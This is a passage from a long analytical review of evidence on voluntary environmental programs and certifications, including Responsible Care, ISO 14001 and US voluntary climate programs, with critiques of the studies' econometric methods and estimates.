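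The conflict may arise partly because a few very dirty plants dominate the average. The model estimates percentage changes and gives every plant the same weight, so a small plant that doubles its emissions counts as much as a huge one that halves them. In the draft, the program's effect was also more favorable at dirtier plants. The program may therefore have reduced members' total pollution even though the average member plant polluted more than it otherwise would have. People near the plants are exposed to the amount released, so the average percentage change across plants is an incomplete measure of harm.

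### If plants share technology

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that using pressure on a firm's other plants as an instrument assumes that its plants do not share technology for reducing pollution. Suppose pressure in New Jersey leads Dow to develop a better filter there, which it then installs in Louisiana. Pollution in Louisiana falls without any help from Responsible Care, but the estimate includes that fall as an effect of the program. If pressure makes firms more likely to join, sharing technology makes the program look better than it was, so sharing can't explain an estimated increase in pollution.

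A firm might also respond to pressure by moving its dirtiest production. If Dow shifted it from New Jersey to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise, and the method would count the increase as an effect of the program. Controlling for the number of employees at each plant would not fully solve this, because a dirtier product does not necessarily need more workers.

The draft also gives mixed evidence on whether pressure makes firms join. In one specification, firms were more likely to join if more of their other plants' pollution fell under the federal standards. In another, they were less likely to join if more of their plants were in counties that violated air-quality limits. If pressure discourages joining, the biases described above reverse.

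With several instruments, researchers can test whether the instruments all imply the same effect. If they don't, at least one is invalid. The draft's instruments passed this test. But if technology spreads within firms, every characteristic of a firm's other plants could have the same flaw, and the instruments could all imply the same wrong effect. The program's purpose also makes it hard to assume that technology doesn't spread this way. Responsible Care held workshops so that rival companies could learn from each other, and plants with the same owner could presumably do so more easily.

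### Fewer accidents, according to one study

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a benefit when they studied accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* combined the pollution inventory with federal records of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The data covered 2,963 plants and 304 such accidents between 1988 and 2001. Member plants had the higher accident rate, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants.

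After correction for selection, membership prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%. It reduced accidents that involved chemical processes or violations related to the program's codes by an estimated 86%. It had no significant effect on fatal accidents.

| Estimated accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
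| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents related to processes or codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The first two rows of the table cannot both be right. Accidents related to processes or codes are a subset of all serious accidents, yet the table implies that, if they had not joined, members would have had more accidents in the subset than in total. The researchers estimated each row separately, and the contradiction shows how imprecise the figures are. Both results are significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for all accidents also implies that members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members actually had. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

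The instrument in this study was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required firms to cut those pollutants, so the program's pollution code would cost firms with a high share less, giving them more reason to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that burning off or absorbing fumes does little to prevent falls or explosions, and that separate agencies regulate pollution and workplace safety. This is plausible, although a firm that rebuilds a process to meet a pollution rule could also make it safer or more dangerous.

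They found that a higher share made firms more likely to join. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) found the opposite in an appendix to a later study of accidents. An instrument can work whether it makes joining more or less likely, but the reversal casts doubt on the explanation of why this one should work.

### How accidents and pollution could respond differently

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the program reduced accidents but not pollution because improving safety cost firms less and was more profitable. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, while cutting a pollutant that the law does not limit may not be profitable. Closer attention from managers can prevent accidents, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate, but cutting pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process.

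The program's procedures also worked more by putting pressure on managers than by changing machinery. Chief executives signed the annual reports, plants audited their own safety, and leaders of the larger firms pressed firms that had fallen behind at regional meetings. Because the industry created the program after Bhopal, plant managers may have given the safety codes priority over the pollution code.

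Measurement may account for some of the difference. A death or several hospital admissions are hard to leave out of the records, while firms estimate and report their own emissions. King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported more cautiously or accurately than other firms. If joining led firms to report more completely, some of the 15.9% increase would be in reported rather than actual emissions.

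The contrast could also arise because the two studies used different instruments and models. The evidence for the accident benefit is also fragile. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues estimated a similar model for 1995–2010 and found no significant benefit of membership. They suggest that the program might have helped only in its early years, or that other firms had caught up.

### What outside certification added from 2005

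In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require every member to be certified by an independent auditor. The first round ran from 2005 to 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. They could choose an audit designed for Responsible Care or one that also covered ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard. Either way, auditors checked that a firm had a management system and could show progress, but did not hold it to a particular level of emissions or accidents.

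The new rule created a natural experiment, a change that resembles an experiment but wasn't designed as one. Most of the affected firms had joined years earlier, so they had not chosen the program for its outside audits. Researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing the change among members from before to after 2005 with the change among non-members. Unlike the earlier fixed-effects estimate, this comparison uses every member. It measures the effect of adding certification to an existing program, not the effect of joining.

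Members that disliked the new rule could still leave the association before it took effect. The accident and emissions studies excluded plants that moved between the two groups, so their results apply to members that stayed. The association refused to provide membership records for 2002–04, so the researchers assumed that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout.

The timing could hide a real effect in two ways. Members had almost three years' notice, so some may have improved before 2005. Others did not obtain a certificate until 2007, although the studies treated them as certified from 2005. The association also introduced a new management system shortly before the audits began, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the auditors caused it.

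Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification. A 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado shows that the answer could again depend on whether emissions are compared in pounds or in percentages. In a simple comparison, the gap between members' and non-members' average emissions narrowed after 2005 by about 58,000 pounds per plant, a statistically significant change. But members' emissions had started higher, and in percentage terms they fell no faster than non-members'.

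Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. Their 2014 draft gives yearly counts for a larger sample, which included nearly the same plants throughout.

| Serious accidents a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Member plants | 3.2 | 3.8 |
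| Other plants | 5.9 | 6.0 |

These counts are no evidence that certification helped, but they are too small to rule out a large effect. The draft's main estimate was that certification raised accidents by 0.09 per 100 plants a year, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.44 to a rise of 0.62. Member plants averaged 0.81, so certification could have halved their accidents or increased them by three-quarters. The published study had fewer than half as many observations, so it was probably no more precise.

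Certification may also have had less left to change by 2005. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, according to a draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Non-members, which Responsible Care did not audit, therefore had to do much of what its auditors checked at members.

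## ISO 14001 environmental certificates

Some Responsible Care members chose an audit that also covered ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched the standard in 1996, and organizations in any industry can apply for certification. By the end of 2007, more than 150,000 facilities in 148 countries had earned certificates (Blackman 2011, *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries*). ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, also covers management systems.

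### What the auditor checks

A plant that wants a certificate must write an environmental policy, plan how to carry it out, follow the plan, audit its own results and correct any failures. An independent auditor then confirms that it has done so, and the certificate lasts three years.

This makes ISO 14001 a process standard, which specifies how a plant should manage its environmental effects. An outcome standard would specify a result, such as the most solvent a plant may release in a year. A factory that releases one ton of solvent and another that releases 100 tons can both hold ISO 14001 certificates, as long as each has a working management system and keeps trying to improve. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) contrasts this approach with the fixed discharge limits of US regulation and notes that ISO 14001 "was not intended as a policy instrument".

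Certified plants are supposed to obey environmental law, but Blackman notes that the strictness of this requirement varies between and within countries. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) reports that plants with poor compliance records can join and have to show only a commitment to improving their compliance. Setting up a system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

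A process standard could still reduce harm. Potoski and Prakash suggest that some plants break the law out of ignorance, which a management system can correct, and that others break it deliberately, which an outside audit can discourage. But a firm can also do what it must to get the certificate and change little else, which *Greener standards, cleaner production* (2025) calls symbolic adoption.

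### Time out of compliance with US air rules

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, of which 151 had certificates by December 2001. For each facility, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance with clean air rules. Using a two-stage correction much like the one in the 33/50 studies, they estimated that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The 95% range is 1 to 14 points.

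The raw difference was much smaller. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%. These figures don't quite fit their reported average of 11.4% for the whole sample, since 96% of it was uncertified. If the estimate is right, certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification, so certification cut their time out of compliance by 40%. As in Innes and Sam's study of 33/50, the estimate implies that the firms that joined had unrecorded traits that would otherwise have made them worse than average. Certification was also associated with better compliance in simpler models that didn't correct for such traits.

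Potoski and Prakash used each facility's toxic emissions in 1995–96 as the instrument. They argue that emissions affect compliance only by influencing the decision to certify, because clean air rules mostly dictate equipment and paperwork rather than how much a plant emits. This is doubtful, since a plant that emits more may also have more equipment that can break down and may attract more attention from inspectors. The result did not change when they allowed emissions to affect compliance directly, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that unrecorded factors are normally distributed.

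The study's timing is also imprecise. It counts a facility that earned its certificate in late 2001 as certified throughout 2000 and 2001, so some of the compliance it credits to certification came before the certificate. Inspectors may have missed more violations at certified plants. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment to the environment, and if inspectors therefore visited certified plants less often, they would have recorded fewer violations there.

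A companion study, Potoski and Prakash (2005), *Covenants with weak swords*, also corrected for selection and found that certified facilities reduced their toxic emissions more than uncertified ones. The title refers to ISO 14001's weak monitoring and sanctions. The study appears to use the same 151 certified facilities as the first, so it adds less evidence than a study of different facilities would.

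### Mexican plants that certified after a fine

Blackman asked whether certification in Mexico attracted plants that already obeyed the law, and whether it improved compliance afterwards. The data covered 80,611 plants, 298 of them certified, and every fine that the federal environmental enforcement agency issued between 1992 and 2009. The agency fined 34% of the certified plants at least once, compared with 2% of the others. That comparison counts fines from both before and after certification, and the certified plants were larger.

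To account for the order of events, Blackman used a duration model, which estimates the chance that a plant without a certificate will get one in a given year. A fine in the previous three years roughly doubled that chance, while older fines had no significant effect. Certification therefore attracted plants in trouble with regulators as well as clean ones. Exporters and plants that assembled imported parts for export were also more likely to certify.

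Blackman then matched each certified plant with uncertified plants that had almost the same estimated chance of certifying that year. This estimate, called a propensity score, combines many traits into one number, so a researcher doesn't need to find a plant identical in size, industry, location and history of fines. Close matches were easy to find because there were 269 uncertified plants for each certified one.

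From the year after certification, certified plants averaged 0.023 fines a year, or one every 43 years. Blackman matched them with uncertified plants in five ways, and the difference was never more than 0.003 fines a year or statistically significant. Because fines were so rare, the study could rule out only reductions larger than about 30% of the rate certified plants would have had without certification (42% of their actual rate). It would therefore have detected an effect as large as Potoski and Prakash's 40%, although they measured months out of compliance rather than fines.

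Blackman had no data on inspections. If inspectors visited plants more often after certification, a real improvement in compliance might not have reduced fines. If they visited less often, certification would look better than it was. Blackman found similar results among the 2,278 large manufacturing plants that the agency was most likely to target, but inspectors may well have treated certified plants differently within that group. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, studied another Mexican scheme, the Clean Industry Program, and concluded that authorities seemed to use certificates to decide which plants to inspect.

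### Estimates for the dirtiest plants

Certification might matter most at dirty plants, which have more pollution left to cut. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, looked for this pattern among 678 US factories that made cars, aircraft and other transportation equipment. They used quantile regression, which estimates the effect of certification at several points in the distribution of toxic releases instead of only on average. Their instrument was ISO 9001, a quality management certificate.

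| Point in the distribution of releases | Estimated effect of certification | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 96% cut | Cut of over 99% to a rise of 357% |
| 50th percentile | 68% cut | Cut of over 99% to a rise of 700% |
| 75th percentile | 67% cut | Cut of over 99% to a rise of 219% |
| 90th percentile | 27% cut | Cut of 99% to a cut of 22% |

After the estimates are converted from logarithms to percentages, only the one for the dirtiest plants is statistically significant. The estimates don't support the contrast Nemati and colleagues draw between large firms, where they conclude that encouraging certification might reduce pollution, and small firms, which they conclude might need other incentives or regulations. The estimated cuts are larger at the cleaner plants, but so imprecise that they are consistent with almost any effect.

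Only 37 of the factories had ISO 14001 certificates, which helps explain the wide ranges. The data also cover only 2013, so they don't show how dirty a plant was before it was certified. A plant that was very dirty when it was certified and then cleaned up would appear among the cleaner plants.

Other evidence on initial pollution is also inconclusive. When Potoski and Prakash looked only at facilities with perfect past compliance records, the estimated benefit fell from 7.7 to 6.5 points, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures. In the studies of 33/50 and Responsible Care, membership seemed to increase pollution at some of the cleaner plants. According to Nemati and colleagues, this could happen with ISO 14001 if a certificate attracts customers and the plant pollutes more as it raises production to serve them.

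### How an instrument fails

Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, found that the standard's effect on pollution varied by country and by type of environmental impact. They suggest that the standard may work better where there are clear cost savings and for impacts that the law regulates only indirectly. They warn that the usual instrumental variables may not be enough to correct for selection into certification.

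Local regulatory pressure can make certification appear to reduce pollution when it doesn't. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that strict inspectors cover 100 plants while lenient inspectors cover 100 similar ones. Certificates help plants impress strict inspectors, so 30 plants in the first group certify and only 10 in the second. Strict inspectors also make plants repair leaks, which reduces their average pollution from 100 units to 96.

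A researcher who uses strict inspection as an instrument divides the 4-unit gap in pollution by the 20-point gap in certification, and concludes that each certificate cuts pollution by 20 units. All of that is error. In general:

estimate = true effect + (direct effect of the instrument on pollution ÷ change it causes in the share of plants certified)

When the plant itself is under pressure, a direct effect of that pressure is hard to rule out. The Responsible Care study tried to avoid this problem by using pressure on a firm's *other* plants.

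This error can be large. In Potoski and Prakash's data, moving from a low to a high number of inspections raised the predicted chance of certification only from 1.9% to 2.6%. They included inspections as a control. If they had used inspections as their instrument instead, and inspections had directly reduced time out of compliance by 0.1 percentage points, the error would have been about 14 points, nearly twice their actual estimate.

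ISO 9001 may fail for a similar reason. It clearly predicts ISO 14001 certification, since the two standards have a similar structure and staff whose plant has passed one audit know what to expect from the next. But the method also requires that quality management not affect pollution directly. A factory that makes fewer defective parts may use less paint and solvent, and Nemati and colleagues' method would then attribute reductions caused by ISO 9001 to ISO 14001.

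The bias could also go the other way. *Greener standards, cleaner production* found that companies with more quality certification emitted more greenhouse gases per unit of energy, after controlling for ISO 14001. Greenhouse gases are a different kind of pollution from toxic releases, but this finding is a reason to doubt that quality certification is irrelevant to the environment. The paper's literature review lists two Korean studies from 2022 that also used ISO 9001 as an instrument. One, by Jeong and Lee, found that ISO 14001 reduced pollution but made plants less energy-efficient, partly because pollution-control equipment uses energy.

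### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Greener standards, cleaner production* followed 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022 and measured the share of each company's facilities that had ISO 14001 certificates. According to its main estimates, going from no certified facilities to all of them reduced energy use per unit of output by about 16% in the same year and greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy by about 13%. The share of energy from renewable sources rose by 5.5 percentage points. The effect on emissions per unit of non-renewable energy was not significant.

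The study uses data from each company's own past as instruments, mainly earlier levels of certification and earlier changes in it, so it doesn't need an outside influence such as ISO 9001. It also accounts for permanent differences between companies. But like fixed effects, it can't separate certification from other changes a company makes at the same time. If a five-year efficiency drive began alongside certification, certification in the second year would predict energy savings in the fourth, even if the drive caused all of them.

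The model's long-run implications are also implausible. In the model, each year's energy intensity depends heavily on the previous year's, with a coefficient of 0.966. A permanent change in certification therefore has a long-run effect of −0.179 ÷ (1 − 0.966), or about −5.3 on a logarithmic scale, a 99% fall in energy use per unit of output. The short-run estimates could still be roughly right, but the model can't be a good description of how companies change over a decade.

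Preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada found that a 1% increase in certificates is associated with a 0.14% reduction in emissions per unit of GDP, according to EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026). The data cover 83 countries over more than two decades, according to ESG News' *ISO Sets New Global Standard for Environmental Performance*. At that rate, twice as many certificates would go with about 9% lower emissions per unit of GDP. But countries that adopt cleaner technology or tighter regulation may also gain certificates, so the association is weak evidence of how a certificate affects a plant's emissions.

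*The selection and treatment effects of ISO 14001* (Carrillo-Labella, Fort and Saïsset, 2026) aims to separate the effect of certification from the choice to certify, but it studies the finances of food and farming businesses, not their pollution.

### The management system and the certificate

A plant can run an environmental management system without having it certified. Comparing certified plants with plants that have no system therefore combines the effect of the system with the effect of the audit. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) separated the two effects in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, using data on 7,899 US manufacturing facilities. According to Blackman's summary, adopting a system reduced toxic emissions, but certifying it brought no further reduction. Firms also choose whether to adopt a system, so the lower emissions may partly reflect which firms chose to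 do so.

*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (Zobel, 2016) compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had ISO 14001 systems with 50 that had none, over 12 years. It accounted for improvements that firms had made before adopting a system, which most of the other studies could not do. It found no significant differences in air or water emissions, waste, or use of energy and other resources. With so few firms and no controls for other differences between them, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

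This research shows that an audited process standard can attract firms with poor records, and that certified plants have sometimes improved more than others. It has not established that the audit itself reduces pollution, though a moderate benefit remains possible. The certificate is poor evidence that a particular plant is clean, because the auditor did not have to check the plant's pollution against a limit.

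## Voluntary climate programs and the pooled record

In the 1990s, US climate policy relied largely on voluntary programs with even weaker requirements than ISO 14001. The EPA ran Climate Wise from 1993 to 2000. Industrial firms that joined had to estimate their emissions, list the actions they would take and set a goal for 2000. In return, they received free technical advice and public recognition. The Department of Energy's 1605(b) register, named after a section of a 1992 law, simply let organizations report what they had done to reduce emissions.

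### Matching plants through census records

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, studied both programs using confidential Census Bureau records on manufacturing plants. They linked 377 of the 671 Climate Wise members to the records, covering 2,311 plants, and 83 of the 383 1605(b) reporters, covering 1,791 plants. Many of the unlinked 1605(b) reporters were power companies, which the manufacturing records don't cover.

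The typical Climate Wise plant shipped about 26 times as much by value as the typical plant in the records, so comparing members with all non-members would mostly have compared big plants with small ones. Like Blackman in Mexico, Morgenstern and colleagues therefore matched plants on the propensity score, the estimated chance of joining. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate each plant's chance of joining in a given year from its size, its spending on fuel and electricity, its growth, its industry and its region.
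2. Pair each plant that joined with the non-member that had the closest estimated chance in that year.
3. For both plants, measure the change in energy spending from the year before the member joined to one, two or three years after.
4. Subtract the non-member's change from the member's, and take the average or median of all the pairs.

Suppose a plant with a 4% chance of joining does so in 1996, and its electricity bill rises by 6% between 1995 and 1998. The bill of its match, which also had a 4% chance but stayed out, rises by 9%. This pair contributes an estimated effect of −3 percentage points.

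The two plants in a pair may differ a lot, since a large plant in one industry can have the same chance of joining as a fast-growing plant in another. But among plants with the same chance of joining, members and non-members have the same mix of recorded traits on average. The differences within pairs therefore tend to cancel out if the model in step 1 is about right. The last two steps are an ordinary difference-in-differences.

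| Median effect of joining on spending | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1605(b), fuel | +2% | +3% | −5% |
| 1605(b), electricity | −4%* | −3% | −5%* |
| Climate Wise, fuel | −1% | +3% | −1% |
| Climate Wise, electricity | 0% | +2% | −1% |

These estimates come from the model with the most controls, and asterisks mark those that are statistically significant. Across all their models, Morgenstern and colleagues concluded that the effects were no more than 10% and probably less than 5%. In some models, Climate Wise appeared to raise electricity spending by 3–5% for up to two years, and 1605(b) appeared to lower it by 4–8% for at least three. A revised version, *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the United States* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2010), describes the evidence for the 1605(b) reduction as the stronger of the two. Even that evidence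 is thin, because only 7 of the 72 median estimates in the 2007 draft were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% level.

The researchers also tried the two-stage correction used in the 33/50 studies. Their instruments were the distance to the nearest EPA regional office and local membership in an environmental organization, but neither predicted joining well. The estimated effect of Climate Wise on electricity spending ranged from a 76% cut for plants that joined in 1999 to an 82% rise for those that joined in 1994. The researchers distrusted these results and relied on matching instead.

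### What matching cannot remove

Matching balances only recorded traits. A plant whose managers had already budgeted for new boilers might join Climate Wise to get credit for them, and that plan would not appear in the census data.

The researchers' measure of growth may have biased their results. Faster-growing plants were more likely to join, so the model included growth in the value of shipments, which depends on both price and quantity. If a member makes 10% more goods and its matched nonmember raises prices by 10%, they appear to have grown equally, although only the member needs more electricity. Matching would then attribute the extra electricity to the program. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the apparent increase in electricity use under Climate Wise. Another is that members replaced fuel burned on site with electricity, which reduced their direct emissions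 but moved some of the pollution to power plants.

Most organizations that reported to 1605(b) also belonged to other voluntary programs, so part of any reduction may be due to those programs. Energy spending is also an imperfect measure of emissions. A plant that switches from coal to gas can emit less without spending less, and a chemical plant can cut emissions of nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, without changing its energy bill.

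A small effect is plausible in any case, because energy costs money and firms had a reason to save it even without a program. They had little financial reason to cut toxic releases.

### Reductions that firms chose to report

A firm reporting to 1605(b) could cover the whole company or a single project. It could measure reductions against a past year or an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted, and report either total emissions or emissions per unit of output. Reported reductions in direct emissions grew from 63 million metric tons in 1994 to 277 million in 2004.

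Under these rules, a power company could truthfully report a reduction while its emissions rose. If it emitted 100 units, saved 5 by repairing one plant and added 12 by expanding another, it could report only the repair, a cut of 5, even though its emissions had risen to 107.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that electric utilities reported to a voluntary register with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions increased, and non-participants' emissions fell. Participants tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure and may have been growing faster, so these results don't mean that the register raised emissions. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity (emissions relative to output).

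A program's own reports are poor outcome data even if every entry is accurate. Members choose what to include, and there is no comparison group because non-members file nothing. Members can also stop reporting, perhaps because they have little progress to show. In Tox-Minus, an Ohio program, all 53 members contributed to the first progress report but only 42 to the second.

Company-wide reports have problems too. Cohen and Rouen found that a large majority of S&P 500 companies revise their annual greenhouse gas disclosures, and that more than 135 million tons of emissions had gone unreported. The Department of Energy tightened 1605(b) in 2006 with rules on certification and independent verification. It later proposed to rescind them, according to *CEI comments on repealing DOE's 1605(b) Regulations*, a filing by the Competitive Enterprise Institute supporting the repeal.

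Even with independent data, a program's measured effect can depend on which outcome is chosen. Matisoff (2011), in *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, matched power plants whose owners answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary survey run for investors, with plants whose owners did not. Participation was associated with lower carbon intensity but had no effect on total emissions. Intensity is the better measure of how cleanly a plant runs, but a plant's effect on the climate depends on its total emissions.

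### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge was an agreement between the Department of Energy and the electric utility industry, which hoped to avoid regulation of greenhouse gases. Each utility chose its own commitment for the year 2000, faced no penalty for missing it and could quit at any time. The 124 agreements covered utilities responsible for about 60% of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

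Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities, including non-participants, over the program's whole life. They found no significant difference in emissions reductions between participants and non-participants. But early joiners, which signed up at an official ceremony in March 1995, reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants, while later joiners did not. An average over all members can hide such an effect. If half the members cut emissions by an extra 6% and the other half by nothing extra, the average effect is 3%, which is harder to detect.

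Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe the late joiners' participation as largely symbolic. Staying out had become embarrassing by then. Nine months after the ceremony, an advocacy group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined.

The early joiners' larger cuts may still be due more to selection than to the program. These utilities faced more political pressure in their home states and had invested more in environmental improvements before the program began. The department had also suggested that reductions might earn credit under future regulation, which gave firms that were already cutting emissions a reason to register early. A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another also do not prove that the two groups differ. The study does show that results from a program's first members may not apply to those that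 join later, when membership has become normal.

### Ohio's invitations and the triple difference

In September 2007 the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters of toxic chemicals to join Tox-Minus, a program whose members set their own five-year reduction goals. Of the 53 facilities that joined, 44 had received invitations and 9 had not. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of joining from the effect of receiving a letter that showed the regulator was watching.

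In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, three economists at the federal EPA, matched 48 members with 48 similar non-members. Members' average air emissions fell by 69% between 2003 and 2012, compared with 56% for their matches. They then used a triple difference, which compares one difference-in-differences with another. Their main estimates in pounds imply the following changes in a facility's annual air emissions, relative to facilities that were not invited and did not join.

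| | Joined | Did not join | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | −890,000 | −708,000 | −182,000 |
| Not invited | −579,000 | 0 | −579,000 |

Each entry in the first two columns is a change over time. Subtracting across a row gives the difference-in-differences for joining, and subtracting the bottom row's result from the top row's gives the triple difference, about +400,000 pounds. Taken at face value, this means joining reduced emissions less at invited facilities than at uninvited ones, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

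Researchers often use a triple difference to remove selection. If facilities that join would have cut emissions faster anyway, and by the same amount in both rows, subtracting one row from the other removes that difference. But the uninvited joiners in Tox-Minus were full members, so the subtraction also removes any effect of joining that the two rows share. It therefore tests only whether joining worked better for invited facilities than for uninvited ones. To test whether joining worked at all, researchers would need a bottom row showing something the program could not affect, such as pollutants it did not cover.

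Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the invitation reduced emissions whether or not a facility joined. The estimated 708,000-pound cut among invited facilities that stayed out is statistically significant. But the invited facilities were the largest emitters, which can inflate an estimate in pounds, as in Innes and Sam's study of 33/50. When the researchers used logarithms, which compare percentage changes, they estimated that an invitation raised emissions by 3%, which is effectively zero. Some of the cut in pounds may also be due to chance, because Ohio chose the facilities by their 2005 emissions alone, and some probably had unusually high emissions that year.

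The evidence on joining is no firmer. The 579,000-pound difference among uninvited facilities is statistically significant, but only seven of those in the sample joined. The logarithmic estimates in both rows imply that joining cut emissions by more than half, but Griffiths and colleagues found no statistically significant effect.

### Pooling the studies

Pooling studies can reduce the uncertainty that comes from small samples. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies from 1999–2007, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than participants in programs that relied on self-monitoring. Darnall blamed the lack of outside oversight, which she said let some members take credit without pursuing the goals.

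This is suggestive evidence for outside monitoring, but the gap could have other causes. Of the programs that EPOnline names, which include 33/50, Climate Challenge and Responsible Care, only ISO 14001 relied on outside auditors for most of the period. ISO 14001 also differs from the others in its requirements, its cost and the firms it attracts. Pooling the studies can't remove selection bias either. If the original studies understate the benefits because dirtier firms joined, their average will too, and a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

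Estimates also depend on what researchers compare members with. *Evaluating Voluntary Programs in the United States* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) summarized evaluations of six energy and climate programs along with 33/50.

| Program | Compared with | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| UK climate agreements | Forecast negotiated with the government | 9% of emissions |
| Japanese industry's action plan | The industry federation's own forecast | 5% of emissions |
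| German cement industry's pledge | Forecast from past performance | None |
| Danish energy agreements | Non-participants | 4–8% of energy use |
| Climate Wise | Matched non-participants | 3% of fuel spending, but a 6% rise for electricity |
| California's advice to households | Non-participants | 2–4% of energy use |

They put the typical effect of the energy programs at about 5%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. The largest estimate, for the UK, relies on a forecast that participants had an interest in setting high. The British and Danish programs also offered large tax rebates, so their results provide little evidence about programs that offer only recognition.

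Later reviews are broader. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* found 37 relevant studies of certification for goods and services. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* combined 103 studies of 23 programs to examine whether stricter internal rules make a program work better. Most earlier studies looked at a single program, so they could not compare designs.

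### When non-members learn too

All the comparisons with non-members could miss a benefit if non-members learned from the program. Lyon and Maxwell (2007) argue in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* that government programs can spread information about cheap ways to cut pollution, and that this information is likely to reach non-members unless it is commercially sensitive. Members and non-members may therefore perform equally well after the early phases of a successful program.

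Suppose a program teaches its members a way to cut their energy use by 5%, and non-members gradually adopt it. Without the program, no one would have learned it.

| Energy use | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Non-members | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Similar firms the program never reached | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Comparing members with non-members gives an effect of 4 points in the first year and zero in the third, even though by then the program is saving more energy than ever.

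A program that did nothing would produce the same zero, so the objection needs its own evidence. Researchers can check whether a gap between members and non-members opens early and then closes. They can also compare non-members that had close contact with members or program staff to non-members that had little. Or they can use firms the program could not have reached, such as those in other states, as the comparison group. A 2012 study by Linda Bui and Samuel Kapon, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, took this last approach. It found that state pollution-prevention programs cut the average facility's annual toxic releases by 10–15% compared with facilities in states without such programs. This comparison counts any benefit to non-members, but states that start programs may differ in other ways, such as how strictly they regulate.

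Lange (2009), in *Evaluating Voluntary Programs with Spillovers*, found evidence for the objection in a program that encouraged the reuse of ash and other waste from burning coal. The program looked unsuccessful in the usual comparison of members with non-members, but successful once Lange accounted for its influence on non-members.

The other climate and toxics programs show less sign of this pattern. Griffiths and colleagues looked for larger reductions in the early years of Tox-Minus and found none, either among members or among invited facilities. The Climate Wise estimates were already close to zero after one year, and the 1605(b) estimates for electricity had not shrunk by the third year. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite an earlier study of Climate Challenge that found no significant difference between participants and non-participants in 1995–97. Learning by non-members could explain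 these results only if they learned almost as fast as members.

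## Green building labels and pass marks

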